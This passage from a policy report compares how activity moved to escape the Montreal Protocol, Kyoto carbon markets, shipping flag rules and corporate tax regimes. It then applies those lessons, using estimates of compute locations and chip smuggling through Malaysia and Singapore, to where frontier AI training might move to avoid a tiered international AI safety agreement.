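The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did not prevent smuggling between members. In the mid-1990s CFCs were scarce and heavily taxed in the United States but cheap in Russia, China and India. Smugglers often labelled new CFCs as recycled, because trade in recycled material was still legal. Estimates at the time put worldwide smuggling at anywhere from about 10,000 to more than 30,000 tonnes a year, so they give little more than the order of magnitude. China and India could still produce CFCs lawfully under Article 5, which gave developing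 countries more time to phase them out. Russia had no such extension and had missed its deadline.

The members responded by introducing export and import licences and a rule aimed at the false labels. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4A*, a party that fails to stop production on time must ban exports of used, recycled and reclaimed supplies of the chemical, except for destruction. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for second-hand chips, because if only new servers needed a licence, a trader could describe them as used.

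### Hidden production in a state that was already bound

The best-documented breach of the Montreal Protocol concerns CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Emissions should have kept falling after 2010 as the gas left in old foam and refrigerators slowly leaked out. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25%, since 2012.

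Scientists calculated global CFC-11 emissions from the gas's concentration at stations far from any factory, which is possible because CFC-11 breaks down at a known rate. To find the source of the new emissions, they used stations in South Korea and Japan, where the concentration jumps when the wind has crossed a polluting region, and traced the air back with weather models. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* reports that increases in China, probably from new production, accounted for a substantial part of the global rise. The underlying paper by Rigby, Park and colleagues put eastern China's share at 40 to 60% or more. Many other regions had no station close enough to measure their emissions.

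Technical experts advising the parties concluded that old stocks could not explain the extra CFC-11. According to the Ozone Secretariat, their analysis pointed to undisclosed production that began around 2007, most likely for insulating foam. Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) found that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, below their pre-2013 level. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, the parties then set out to strengthen enforcement of the Montreal Protocol as a whole.

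China was an Article 5 country, but its extra time to comply ran out in 2010, and the emissions rose after that. The failure was therefore one of enforcement in a fully bound state, rather than a haven created by lighter duties. Nobody reported the problem until about five years after emissions rose, and perhaps eleven years after the hidden production began. Correcting it then took only a year or two. An AI agreement would have no equivalent of the atmosphere, where every tonne shows up whether or not governments declare it.

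### Kyoto: what the models predicted

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is closer to the hundred-state agreement in this report's example. It set binding emission targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Union, but none for developing countries, including China and India. The United States declined to ratify it, objecting that its companies would be at a disadvantage against competitors in countries without targets.

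Before any data existed, economists estimated carbon leakage with simulations of the world economy. A typical model has equations for consumers, industries and trade in each region, fitted to data from a base year. The modeller runs it once without a climate policy and once with a carbon price in some regions, then compares emissions in the other regions. Both runs assume the same background growth, so growth doesn't distort the comparison, but the result depends on assumptions such as how readily buyers switch to foreign steel.

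Those assumptions produced very different results. The simulations reviewed in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) mostly gave leakage rates of 5 to 40%, with one as high as 130%. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies of climate policies in groups of countries. Typical rates were 5 to 25%, with a mean of 14%. When the modellers added a border charge on the carbon in imported goods, the mean fell to 6%.

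A more recent review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), covers systems in which a government caps emissions and companies buy and sell permits. It found an average predicted leakage rate of 27% across 25 modelling studies, with a range from minus 8% to 90%. A negative rate means that emissions also fell outside the system, for instance because cleaner technology spread. Predicted leakage fell by nearly five percentage points for each additional tenth of world emissions that a system covered. One model in the review put leakage at 28% if the European Union acted alone and 3% if China joined it.

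That last result is encouraging for a tiered AI agreement that includes both the United States and China, but much less so if either stays out.

### Kyoto: what later studies measured

Aichele and Felbermayr were the first to test the Kyoto Protocol's effect statistically. They estimated the carbon dioxide released in making the goods that 40 countries traded in 12 industries between 1995 and 2007, then compared trade between pairs of countries before and after one of them took on an emissions target. Imports into countries with targets from countries without them contained about 8% more carbon than they otherwise would have. At least five of the 12 industries showed a clear effect, including basic metals and paper, but textiles and wood products did not.

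The 8% is the increase in the carbon dioxide contained in imports from states without targets. It is sometimes misread as the leakage rate, which is that increase divided by the importing country's own emissions cut. Suppose that a country's imports from these states contain 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Kyoto adds 8 million. Leakage through trade would be 10% if the country cut its own emissions by 80 million tonnes, but 50% if it cut them by only 16 million.

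Studies of emissions trading have mostly found less movement in goods. Chen and colleagues combined 13 estimates from three studies and found no statistically significant effect on international trade. They did find a significant effect on investment when they combined 25 estimates from four studies. French and German companies, for example, opened more subsidiaries outside the European system, especially in industries that need less heavy equipment and can move more easily. China's regional pilot schemes drove investment into regions without a scheme, although the average carbon price was only about $5 a tonne.

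The gap between the models and the measurements has several causes. One is that governments softened the policies they introduced. In its early years, the European system gave exposed industries generous free permits, while many models assumed companies would pay for their emissions. Germany's environment agency also points to low carbon prices (Umweltbundesamt, 2026). It notes that companies cannot easily relocate physical plants, and that they weigh many other factors when choosing a site.

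The two kinds of study also measure different things. When countries with targets burn less coal and oil, world fuel prices fall and other countries burn more. A model of the whole economy can include this effect, but a study that compares trade flows or individual factories will usually miss it. Many models, however, assume capital cannot move between countries, so they leave out the shift in investment that later studies detected most clearly. The low measured rates do not prove that the models were wrong, and they may understate what happens over decades as old plants close and companies build new ones elsewhere.

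That drift could be much faster for AI. A steelworks may run for forty years, whereas developers can build a large data centre in under two years and replace its chips several years later. Under a testing rule, Arden's existing data centres might stay busy while developers built the next generation in Belmar.

Electricity is a closer comparison for rented compute. Carbon markets in California and the north-eastern United States cover power stations inside their borders, but a utility can buy power from a plant in the next state without moving anything, much as an Arden developer can rent chips in Belmar. One model predicted leakage of 45% for the Californian system. In the studies that Chen and colleagues pooled, generation rose outside the regulated states, though the overall effect was not statistically significant. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that leakage is greater when a product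 can be delivered by wire.

### Paying exempt states to destroy a pollutant

Kyoto also let companies in exempt countries earn money from the agreement. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, projects that cut emissions in developing countries received credits, which polluters in countries with targets could buy and count towards their own obligations. About a third of the credits went to projects that destroyed a gas called HFC-23.

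HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22, is a very powerful greenhouse gas. Destroying a tonne of it earned 11,700 credits, one for each tonne of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Destruction cost less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. At that price, a factory could earn more than €280,000 by destroying a tonne of HFC-23, at a cost of less than €12,000. It therefore had a reason to make more refrigerant than it could otherwise sell, or to run the plant to produce more waste gas.

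Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, checked for this by comparing periods when a plant could claim credits with periods when it could not. Plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they were not paid to destroy it, and the crediting rules seemed to determine most of their refrigerant output. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) banned the use of these credits in the European carbon market from 2013, with a short transition. The Commission also objected that production of adipic acid, a nylon ingredient whose manufacture releases nitrous oxide, was shifting from European factories to producers outside the Union, who could earn credits for destroying that gas. This was a true haven effect, but it came from a subsidy to exempt states rather than a burden on bound ones.

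Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, dispute the scale of the harm. They estimated what 12 plants in China and Mexico would each have emitted without the scheme and compared this with the credits each received. Some credits represented no real reduction, but cautious rules left many real reductions without credits, and the two nearly cancelled out. Their result assumes that the plants would not have installed the destruction equipment without the scheme, which is plausible because no law required it. The result is also an average over seven years, so it does not contradict Schneider's finding that plants changed their output to suit the rules.

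States bound by an AI agreement could make the same mistake if they paid Belmar not to host large training runs. Belmar would then have an incentive to announce plans for a data centre it never intended to build. Paying for something Belmar would have no reason to inflate, such as inspectors' salaries, would carry less risk.

HFC-23 later came under the Montreal Protocol, through an amendment that requires members to destroy the by-product as far as practicable. By the end of 2023, every country that reported making HCFC-22 had ratified it. Yet *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) calculated from air measurements that the world emitted about 14,200 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, which is 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes more than the available reports account for. Eastern China alone emitted about 5,600 tonnes, while China reported 900 for the whole country. The difference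 between those two figures explains roughly 40% of the global gap. Much of the rest has not been traced, because no regional estimates exist for several producers, including India, Russia and the United States.

Reported and measured emissions had agreed well for twenty years before they diverged in 2015, two years after the European ban on credits. Some plants may have stopped destroying the gas once the payments ended, but the timing alone doesn't prove this. The question was still open in September 2026, when the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel published its *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), another official report on these emissions.

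### Shipping: a flag of choice and an inspector in port

A ship on the high seas is mainly subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies, and the owner can choose the flag. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register ships for foreign owners and together account for more than two-fifths of the world fleet by carrying capacity. UN Trade and Development finds that about 70% of capacity sails under a flag other than that of the owner's country. Sailors' unions call these "flags of convenience" because owners have used them to avoid taxes, wage rules and strict inspections.

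No other regime considered here has had such a large share of its activity move, and the move is almost entirely paperwork. The 70% does not measure how much safety declined. An open registry becomes a haven only if it also fails to enforce the rules. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have joined the main safety conventions, and their ships have done well in European inspections.

Coastal states found a way to enforce shipping standards without the flag state's help. Under the Paris Memorandum of 1982, maritime authorities in Europe, later joined by Canada, coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors can hold a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it, and the authorities can ban repeat offenders. They inspect ships more often if the flag state has a bad record, so owners who register in a careless state lose time. Members of the main convention on pollution from ships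 must also give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own, so an owner gains nothing in port by registering in a state outside the convention.

Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff followed ships through Swedish inspection records from 1996 to 2001 and found about 60% fewer deficiencies at a ship's next inspection. This is good evidence that inspection improves the ships that keep calling at strict ports, but the study does not cover owners who send their worst ships elsewhere.

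European Union rules require ships that fly a member state's flag to be scrapped at approved yards. But an owner can sell an old ship to a middleman, who registers it under another flag before its last voyage to a cheaper yard. The ship never has to return to a European port, so nobody there can enforce the rule.

Shipping is the only one of these records that concerns safety inspections, so it is the closest to the duties in an AI agreement. If a rule depended on where a developer was registered, developers could avoid it as easily as shipowners change flags. A rule that applied when a developer offered its model to customers in Arden would work like port inspection. It would miss models used only inside the company, just as port inspection misses ships on their way to be scrapped.

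### Corporate tax: collecting what the haven gives up

Companies can move profits even more easily than they can reflag ships. A group can transfer a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax state, which then charges the group's other subsidiaries to use it. The staff, factories and customers stay where they were.

In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated how much profit multinationals shift to tax havens by comparing profits with wages. Foreign-owned companies in havens report far more profit for each dollar of wages than local companies do. In Ireland, foreign-owned companies reported about eight dollars. The economists treated the excess as profit shifted from elsewhere, and estimated that in 2015 multinationals moved to havens about 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries. Some of the excess may be real, since a drug company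 with valuable patents can earn a lot with few employees. Other researchers have shown that some of the data used in this field count the same profit twice, so estimates by other methods can be much lower.

In 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a group based in Arden has a subsidiary in Belmar that earns $100 million, taxed there at 5%. The group owes another $10 million, ignoring a deduction for staff and buildings. Belmar has the first chance to collect this. If it does not, Arden can collect it from the parent company, and if Arden has no rule for doing so, other countries where the group operates can collect it.

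Belmar's low rate no longer saves the group any tax, so Belmar might as well collect the tax itself. Ireland introduced its own top-up tax in 2024, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates did so in 2025. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15%. Economists at the OECD, which hosted the negotiations, predicted in 2024 that the minimum tax would cut the share of multinationals' profits taxed below 15% from about 36% to about 7%. They assumed the tax would apply more widely than it now does.

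In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on companies and investors from countries that applied the rules to American groups. It dropped the idea in June, after the other G7 governments agreed to exempt those groups from collection by third countries. The wider group of about 147 countries and territories adopted the exemption in January 2026, citing the American minimum tax on foreign profits. American groups still owe whatever top-up tax Belmar charges. But if Belmar repealed that tax, no third country could collect the difference from them under the agreement, and Belmar could again compete for their profits, limited only by the American tax.

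The design would suit an AI agreement in some respects. Arden could test any model its own companies trained in Belmar, unless Belmar had already tested it to the same standard. If Arden did not test it, other members could. Belmar would then have little to offer companies trying to avoid tests. But a tax authority can collect a missing payment years later, whereas a test is no use once the model has leaked or caused a disaster. Most leading developers are also in the United States, so an exemption like the one it won in 2026 would remove most of the activity the agreement was supposed to cover.

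### How much of this carries over to AI

| Regime | Who had lighter duties or none | What moved | How much | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Developing countries, until 2010 for CFCs | Smuggled CFCs, then hidden CFC-11 production | CFC-11 emissions rose by about 13,000 tonnes a year | Licences, air monitoring and plant closures |
| Kyoto and carbon markets | Developing countries and unregulated regions | Some carbon-heavy production and new investment | Models averaged 14% and 27% leakage; measured effects on trade were small or absent | Free permits and, in the models, wider coverage and border charges |
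| HFC-23 credits | Developing countries | Output of a gas that earned money when destroyed | Disputed; the net effect may be near zero | The European ban on the credits |
| Shipping | Open registries with weak enforcement | Registrations | About 70% of capacity sails under a foreign flag | Inspection in port |
| Corporate tax | Low-tax states | Reported profits | About 36% of multinationals' foreign profits in 2015 | The 15% minimum tax, now with an American exemption |

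Activities that needed heavy plant moved slowly and in small amounts, while those that needed only paperwork moved in bulk. Frontier training involves both kinds of activity. Data centres are as costly and conspicuous as steelworks, so a mass departure from Arden is unlikely. But renting compute in Belmar requires only a contract, and the trained model is a file that its developer can copy to any country in hours. Trade bans and port inspections work on physical cargo crossing a border, and would do little to stop such a file.

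The concentration of chip supply favours an AI agreement more than anything in the record of climate treaties does. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, which helped members of the Montreal Protocol cut off supplies to non-members. Even fewer companies make advanced chips. A state that could not get chips without accepting some duties would have a strong reason to accept them. The CFC smuggling of the 1990s suggests that some chips would still reach states under a ban, particularly through members that could buy freely. But supplying a frontier training run this way would probably be harder than supplying garages with refrigerant, because a training run needs so many chips in one place.

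The low leakage rates from carbon markets should not be used to forecast leakage from AI safety duties. Governments shielded the most exposed industries from the carbon price, and none of these regimes provides an estimate of how far a company would go to avoid a delayed release. The carbon studies do suggest that the first sign of leakage would be Arden's developers signing leases for new capacity in Belmar. Closures in Arden would probably come later, if at all.

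## Where the compute is and why it is there

Analysts locate AI compute mainly from customs declarations for chips, satellite images of data centres, and the lists of sites that cloud companies publish for their customers. These records consistently show the United States far ahead, but they are much less consistent about the countries that might become havens.

### What each count covers

Customs data give the best totals. Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so trade records cover most shipments to buyers. Epoch AI's figure of 72% for the American share since 2022, quoted earlier, comes from these records. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, by the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the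 computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

An older count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), used public reports on individual clusters, which are groups of chips that work as one machine. It put 75% of their capacity in the United States and 15% in China. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues acknowledge in *GPU Clusters* that the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds. Its American share is still close to the customs estimate, which comes from quite different records.

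Epoch AI also tracks the largest data centres individually. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* that Epoch AI listed about 60 sites running or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China. By September it listed 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, and it now lists 99. When a country's count rises this quickly, it may be because analysts have looked harder there.

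*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by the Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, examines which of the largest providers' cloud regions offered AI chips (a region is a group of data centres that customers rent as one location). Countries with chips suited to training form the "Compute North", those with chips better suited to inference, which means running a finished model, form the "Compute South", and those with no public cloud AI chips are "Compute Deserts". In the follow-up census mentioned earlier, nine of the 33 countries had only inference hardware. Of the 132 hubs, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union, according to ITPro.

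The United States therefore has a fifth of the hubs and roughly three-quarters of the compute. The census doesn't account for the hubs' size and omits sites that developers build for themselves, but it does show that American companies run many hubs abroad. They run 87 worldwide, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, so at least 61 must be outside the United States.

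China's share of the world's AI compute depends heavily on whether chips are counted by owner, location or user. Chinese companies own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The customs estimate puts about 10% in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries and arrives at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about 14% of the world total at the time. The estimates have different dates, so the gaps are only approximate, but a duty based on who uses the compute would reach much more Chinese activity than one based on where the chips are.

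### What is running and what is only planned

Announcements can make a possible haven look far larger than it is. Voronoi, a data graphics site, lists the United Arab Emirates as having more than 23 million H100 equivalents from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to match about 120 H100s, and no chip on the market does. The total probably includes campuses that have been announced but not built.

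The largest of these is a campus in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed no working capacity there in late November 2026. In the latest satellite image, from November 2025, two buildings were partly complete and no others were clearly visible. Epoch AI expected those two to open in December 2026 with 253,000 H100 equivalents, about an eighth of the roughly two million it expected the full campus to reach in January 2028. The owner also needs American permission to buy the chips. In November 2025 the United States allowed the Emirati company G42, the likely owner, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*.

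American plans are bigger still. Epoch AI projects that one site in Shackelford County, Texas, which has no working capacity yet, will have 4.2 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2028. Staff at the Federal Reserve expect the United States to keep its lead through 2030, even with large expansions in Asia and the Middle East.

Southeast Asia already has a very large site in operation, DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts it at 584,000 H100 equivalents, with 473 megawatts of power for its computers and a capital cost of $17.9 billion. That is more than four times the size of the largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's data, although Chinese sites are harder to find. The leading American site was the first in the world to pass this level, in March 2026, about six months before Nusajaya reached it.

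### What a frontier run needs

The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations according to Epoch AI. xAI released the model in July 2025. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of that speed, the run would take about 14.5 million chip-days, or 145,000 H100s working for 100 days.

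Developers now publish less about their training runs, so the size of a current run is a guess. If the compute used in the largest runs has grown fivefold a year, it would now be about ten times what Grok 4 used. The table shows how long each site would take to complete a run of either size if one customer had the whole site.

| Site | Working capacity, in H100 equivalents | Expected capacity | Run the size of Grok 4's | Run ten times larger |
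|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,475,000 | – | 10 days | 3 months |
| New Carlisle, United States | 818,000 | 1.7 million in 2028 | 18 days | 6 months |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | – | 25 days | 8 months |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | 130,000 | – | 4 months | 3 years |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | 84,000 | – | 6 months | nearly 5 years |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 141,000 in 2028 | 6 months | nearly 5 years |
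| Stargate UAE | none listed | 253,000, then 2 million in 2028 | 2 months on the first 253,000 | 19 months on the first 253,000 |

The capacities come from Epoch AI's data centre database and an earlier table of its sites. The times are rough. An H100 equivalent measures only arithmetic speed, though memory and the links between chips also matter a great deal in training. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one site, whether or not a network joins them.

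With those reservations, Nusajaya could repeat the largest run of 2025 in under a month. A run at today's frontier would take perhaps eight months there, which is slow for a developer whose rivals might finish in three. No other working site in Southeast Asia or the Gulf in these data could train nearly as fast. The Abu Dhabi campus, if finished on time, could complete a run at today's frontier in about ten weeks.

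A safety agreement might need to cover more than the newest models. In December 2025, the world's largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Nusajaya is now larger than that data centre was then. If an agreement sets a fixed compute threshold, each year more exempt states will be able to host a run above it.

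### Who uses the chips, and for what

Satellite images don't show who a data centre's customers are. Epoch AI's staff estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, check permits and company statements, and then work out the number of chips from the models the owner could have bought. They concluded that one building at the site Epoch AI calls *Huawei Horinger* was operating, partly because the spinning fans on its cooling towers left coloured smears in the image. The latest images of Nusajaya date from spring 2026, when the four newest buildings were unfinished. The analysts allowed three months to complete them and three more to start them up. They had earlier projected 490,000 H100 equivalents for the same October date, about a sixth less than the current figure, and they still don't know who owns the chips.

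Even a perfect chip count would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions. This split is clearer for companies than for countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI and the four other leading American developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

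The company estimates aren't broken down by country, so they don't show how much of the capacity in Malaysia or the Emirates only runs models. The Oxford categories don't show this either, because chips suited to training can also run finished models. If OpenAI's pattern is typical, final training runs are a minority of the work in a big foreign data centre at any moment. A rule that required operators to report only final runs would produce few reports, but inspectors would have to find those runs among a great deal of other work.

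It is equally unclear where models are trained. American and Chinese developers account for nearly all the frontier training compute in the database that Poleg charts, but the database records the developer's country, so a model that a Californian company trained in Johor would count as American. None of these datasets links a named frontier model to a site in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. This is only weak evidence that nobody has trained one there, since developers seldom publish the location and the chip owner at the region's largest site is unknown. The Chinese engineers described earlier, who carried hard drives to Malaysia, certainly did some training there.

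Three of the sites with known users are in the United States. Anthropic uses New Carlisle, OpenAI uses a site of about a million H100 equivalents in Abilene, Texas, and Meta has its own in Ohio. Congress has not passed a general law requiring safety tests before a frontier model is released, so if light national duties are enough to make a country a haven, the main haven is the United States, where most of the industry started.

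### Why companies build where they do

*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) provides the best evidence on cost. It uses a World Bank model to compare 85 countries as sellers of computing services, accounting for obstacles to cross-border sales such as differing regulations or a lack of trust. Most of the cost of compute is chips, which sell at a world price, so production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20%. Several developing countries could produce compute cheaply, but few could sell much of it abroad, because foreign customers also want stable regulation, enforceable rules on data, reliable power contracts and a government on good terms with their own.

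This result can support either side of the argument about havens. A country with no AI rules because its government regulates very little would be a poor place for a $35 billion data centre, as the owner would also want reliable courts and enforceable contracts. But when costs are so similar, a modest regulatory burden could decide between two well-run countries. The states to watch would be stable ones with good power supplies, access to chips and few duties on AI.

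The costs suggest that testing alone would rarely decide where a developer builds. The difference in building costs is 12% of $35 billion, or $4.2 billion. In the earlier example, testing and delay cost the Arden developer $400 million for one model, so it would take more than ten such models to match that difference. A long pause that cost $6 billion would exceed it.

Johor's growth shows that a rule can change where companies build data centres. From 2019 to 2022, Singapore largely stopped approving new ones because they used so much of its limited land and power. Companies that wanted to serve customers there could build across the border in Johor instead. The business news site BeBeez attributes Johor's boom as much to this overflow as to AI. In Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*, an executive at Castrol, which sells cooling products to data centres, also points to lower construction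 costs.

Johor's climate makes cooling expensive, and Malaysia's water regulator has warned of widespread shortages within five years, according to Fortune (2025). A 500-megawatt AI site, about the size of Nusajaya, can use more electricity than all the households in the state's largest city. Companies came anyway, which suggests they greatly value being close to Singapore.

Singapore's pause is the clearest example in this evidence of a rule moving data centres across a border. Like the export controls, it would probably lead us to overestimate the effect of a duty that companies can meet without moving. It is a better guide to what a freeze on new frontier data centres might do if a neighbouring state with enough power were exempt.

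Taxes and access to chips also affect where compute is located. Many governments waive taxes on data-centre equipment, which can save a lot when chips make up most of the cost. Chinese companies rent computers in Malaysia partly because the same chips may be off limits at home. War can make a location less attractive. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow building and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

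None of these studies or operators mentions avoiding AI safety rules as a reason for choosing a site. But a company would have little reason to admit that motive, and so far few governments have imposed safety duties on training that a company could move to avoid. The lack of cases is reassuring about the past, but it doesn't show how developers would react to a demanding agreement.

### Estimating the chips that smugglers move

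Estimates of chip smuggling start from court cases and press investigations, then add an allowance for undetected cases. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, these chips would supply about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, though estimates of that share range from 1 to 40%.

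Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total number of chips smuggled to China in two ways. One starts with public allegations about chips leaving lawful supply chains, which add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 and 2025, and scales that figure up using a guess at the share of smuggling that came to light. The result is four times the alleged figure if the share was 25%, but only a quarter larger if it was 80%, before subtracting false allegations and chips that never reached China. Epoch AI puts the share between 10 and 80%, and bases its central guess of 25% partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

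Epoch AI's other estimate starts with the Chinese black market, where journalists found dozens of sellers. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by a range for what each sells in a year (204 to 12,000 chips), then added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median estimate through 2025 was 530,000 H100 equivalents based on the allegations and 700,000 based on the market. Combining them gives the 660,000 quoted earlier, or about 3% of the world's AI compute.

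Another analyst, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. The three estimates provide little confirmation of one another, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for its market estimate. A mistake in CNAS's assumptions about sellers would affect all three. Two alleged schemes, neither proven, account for about nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations.

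Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how customs offices classify the same goods. The figures are in dollars and cover many kinds of servers, so they don't show how many AI chips arrived or who bought them.

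For a safety agreement, the number of chips that reach one buyer matters more than the total number smuggled. Many of the dealers journalists interviewed sold a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time, far fewer than the 145,000 H100s needed to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days. But the largest alleged scheme involved about 141,000 H100 equivalents. If the allegation is true and most of those chips went to one customer, smugglers have already moved almost enough for one of the largest training runs of 2025.

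## Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours: rented compute and diverted chips

Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The chips stay in the region, and the practice was largely lawful until November 2026. American investigators also suspect that companies in the region have illegally sent restricted chips on to China. The two practices are easy to confuse because one company, Megaspeed, features in accounts of both.

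### Chips that Chinese companies could use but not import

In 2021 Malaysia approved data-centre investments worth RM1.25 billion (about $300 million), or 0.4% of all the investment it approved that year. In the first half of 2026 it approved RM95.8 billion (about $24 billion), or 43.9%, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Johor became the main hub. Singapore's freeze on new data centres first pushed construction across the border, and Chinese demand helped to sustain it.

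The United States has barred Chinese companies from importing advanced AI chips since 2022, but for four years it mostly let them use the same chips in other countries. The controls applied to exports, so they did not cover chips that a Chinese company rented in Johor, because those chips stayed in Malaysia. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) calls this leasing a loophole that Washington is only now moving to close.

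Industry sources told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. DayOne Nusajaya, the large Johor site, has about 1,200 H100 equivalents per megawatt. At that density, the half serving China would hold about 860,000 H100 equivalents, slightly more than New Carlisle. The true figure is probably much lower, because many servers in Malaysia run social media and online shopping, and some of the 1.4 gigawatts may go to cooling.

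Plans are far larger than this. In early November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, counted 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, nearly 17 times the industry's figure for capacity. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) gives 117 as the number of approved projects, so most of that power is probably for data centres that have not been built, and some may never be. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign up for large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, and reserve half of it for Chinese clients.

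The only numerical limit on Chinese use came from private contracts with Nvidia, which tells its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. Nvidia also requires them to provide some information from know-your-customer checks, which establish who the client is, who owns it and what the service is for. If half of the country's capacity serves China, either many partners were close to the cap or some operators had no such contract.

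The cap did little to limit the size of a training run. Because it was a percentage, a partner that doubled its capacity could also double its Chinese business. At a site as large as Nusajaya, 49% would be about 286,000 H100 equivalents, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about seven weeks.

The Johor contracts are good evidence that a developer can do serious work in a country where it owns no buildings or chips. But the Chinese customers, unlike the Arden developer, could not lawfully buy the chips for use at home, so the contracts are weak evidence that a developer would go there to avoid a safety test.

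### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore is mainly a billing address in the chip trade. It accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only about 1% of the chips were in use there, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Most of the others went straight to buyers' sites in other countries. This is normal for a trading hub, and the gap does not measure smuggling. But it means a company in Singapore can order servers and declare who will use them without the goods ever entering the local market.

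The authorities began investigating this trade in early 2025, after an anonymous tip that servers with Nvidia chips might be going to Malaysia and then to an unknown destination. The home affairs minister said the tip had not come from any foreign government (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud. They charged a fourth person in April 2026, and in July the police announced charges against four companies, including Aperia International.

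These charges are for fraud rather than smuggling because Singapore does not enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Police accuse the suspects of misleading Dell, Supermicro and Asus about who would use the servers, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). American law restricted what these suppliers could ship to China, which gave them a reason to ask about the end user, and Singapore's ordinary fraud law made a false answer a crime. A buyer who told the truth probably would not have got the servers.

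A tiered agreement could use the same combination. Belmar could use a fraud law, without an AI law or an AI agency, to prosecute a company that lied to a chip supplier about a planned training run. The supplier's own government would have to require the supplier to ask about such plans.

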